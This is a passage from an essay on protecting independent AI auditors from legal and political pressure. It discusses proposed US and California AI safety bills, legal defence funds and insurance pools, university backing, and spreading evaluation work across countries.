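*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the SAFE AI Act, which would introduce safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The announcement doesn't mention retaliation against these outside reviewers. States could adopt stronger rules, so they could add this protection themselves. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

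An earlier draft, from June 2026, would have given states less room to regulate AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development might have delayed the yearly audits that Illinois plans to start in 2028. Trahan's later version, the FRONTIER Act, would not override stronger state laws, according to *Transformer*.

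Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. This duty offers some protection, since a company could hardly blame an evaluator for a report the law required. But developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and a company could still hire a more lenient one next time. Registration would also give the Commerce Department a list from which it might remove evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker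 than the FRONTIER Act and says that Anthropic's business interests seem to have won.

California may act first with the Assure Act, a proposal described in Washenko (2026), *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. If it gave private auditors a legal right of entry, they would gain the main advantage of government inspectors without working for the government. But a state law can't protect them from federal immigration or export-control measures.

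### Paying for lawyers

None of these institutions would help an auditor who received a subpoena tomorrow, but researchers in other fields have set up funds for such emergencies. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund began in 2011 to help Michael Mann, a climate scientist, after a campaign group used Virginia's public-records law to request his emails from the University of Virginia. The university resisted, and Virginia's supreme court ruled in its favour in 2014. Paul Fischer, who studied children's recognition of Joe Camel, lost a similar dispute in Georgia after his college sided against him. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, launched in 2023 with initial funding from Google, helps people who face legal threats for good-faith research into security flaws.

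An AI fund would need to choose its cases carefully. Donors gave more than $300,000 to defend the three Data Colada bloggers, so $1 million might pay for about three such cases, but it would have covered only a fifteenth of Media Matters' legal bill. Early advice is much cheaper. If a lawyer charges $500 an hour and needs ten hours to write an objection to a subpoena, $1 million pays for 200 objections. Encode's objection to OpenAI's subpoena apparently ended the matter, so the fund should probably spend first on fast advice and keep full defences for a few important cases. Developers might offer to donate, as Google did for security research, but the fund could accept their money only if donors had no say in which cases it took.

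University researchers may already have some legal protection. California law generally requires a public employer to defend employees who are sued over acts within the scope of their jobs, with exceptions such as fraud and malice. It is less clear whether such a rule covers a subpoena, a blog written at weekends or a student who isn't an employee. A university could promise in writing, in advance, to pay for a lawyer in those situations. A written promise would be harder to reverse than the assurance a university lawyer gave Betty Dong.

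A university's promise to protect AI auditors depends on its willingness to resist pressure. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected its demands. That September a federal judge ruled that the freeze was unlawful retaliation. Harvard has the largest endowment of any university and could afford to wait five months for a decision. A poorer university might decide that defending one researcher's AI audit isn't worth the risk of a similar freeze.

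Small groups without an employer could pool money for legal defence, particularly if commercial insurers refuse to cover them, as happened to The Midas Project. If 100 groups each had a 4 percent chance per year of needing a $150,000 defence, the pool would face an average of four cases a year, costing $600,000, or $6,000 per member. But the members' risks are linked, because one company can pursue several critics at once, as OpenAI did with its subpoenas. If a company sued twelve members in the same year, the pool would need $1.8 million, three times what it would have collected at $6,000 per member. It would therefore have to build up reserves, buy insurance against very bad years, or limit how much it paid for each case.

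Reporters Shield, a similar scheme for investigative journalists that started in 2023, charges news organisations a yearly fee based on their size and helps defend them against lawsuits meant to silence them. The US Agency for International Development had promised up to $9 million to help start it, but the Trump administration shut that agency in 2025. A pool for AI auditors should avoid depending on one government or foundation for most of its money, and should decide in advance whether it covers subpoenas, official investigations and immigration cases. Nancy Olivieri's legal cover, for example, didn't extend to helping her publish.

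### Spreading the work across countries

An organisation with staff, money and data in several countries is harder for one government to close. If the United States refuses a researcher's visa, the researcher can join the project from a partner's office. If a foundation in one country withdraws, another may continue its funding. This arrangement works only if the partners can do the whole job themselves.

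Adan and colleagues found that many international partnerships don't meet this condition. Of the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, only two gave African evaluators a high degree of independence: Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African study of language models. Both teams controlled the computing they needed. SAfriSenti used university hardware and rented computers and had no outside funding, so this kind of independence needn't be expensive. However, relying on volunteers limited the project's size. None of the twelve projects documented access to unreleased versions of companies' private models.

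Rich countries can be in the same position. An international network of AI institutes has published reports on three joint tests, and none of the reports shows Canada or Kenya running a model. Both countries contributed translations and analysis. If the institutes leading the tests had lost their funding halfway through, there is no evidence that Kenya or Canada could have taken over. Adan and colleagues recommend that each partner get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They did not study legal protection. They also count a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, which is fair for the project but is little guide to whether a foundation would renew the grant after a controversial result.

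Working in more countries also exposes auditors to lawsuits in more places, as happened to Media Matters when X sued it abroad. Storing data abroad doesn't protect it from an American subpoena if the recipient still controls the files, and moving them to avoid a court order may be illegal. A partner should hold its own copy from the start, under an agreement that respects the participants' privacy.

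The two auditors with 5,000 prompts could find such a partner at a foreign university before they begin. The partner would have its own account with the chatbot company, a copy of the prompts and results, and written permission to finish and publish the study alone. If the auditor on a work visa had to leave the United States, the study could continue. The company could still close both accounts, and an American order like the June 2026 ban on foreign nationals would shut out the foreign partner first.
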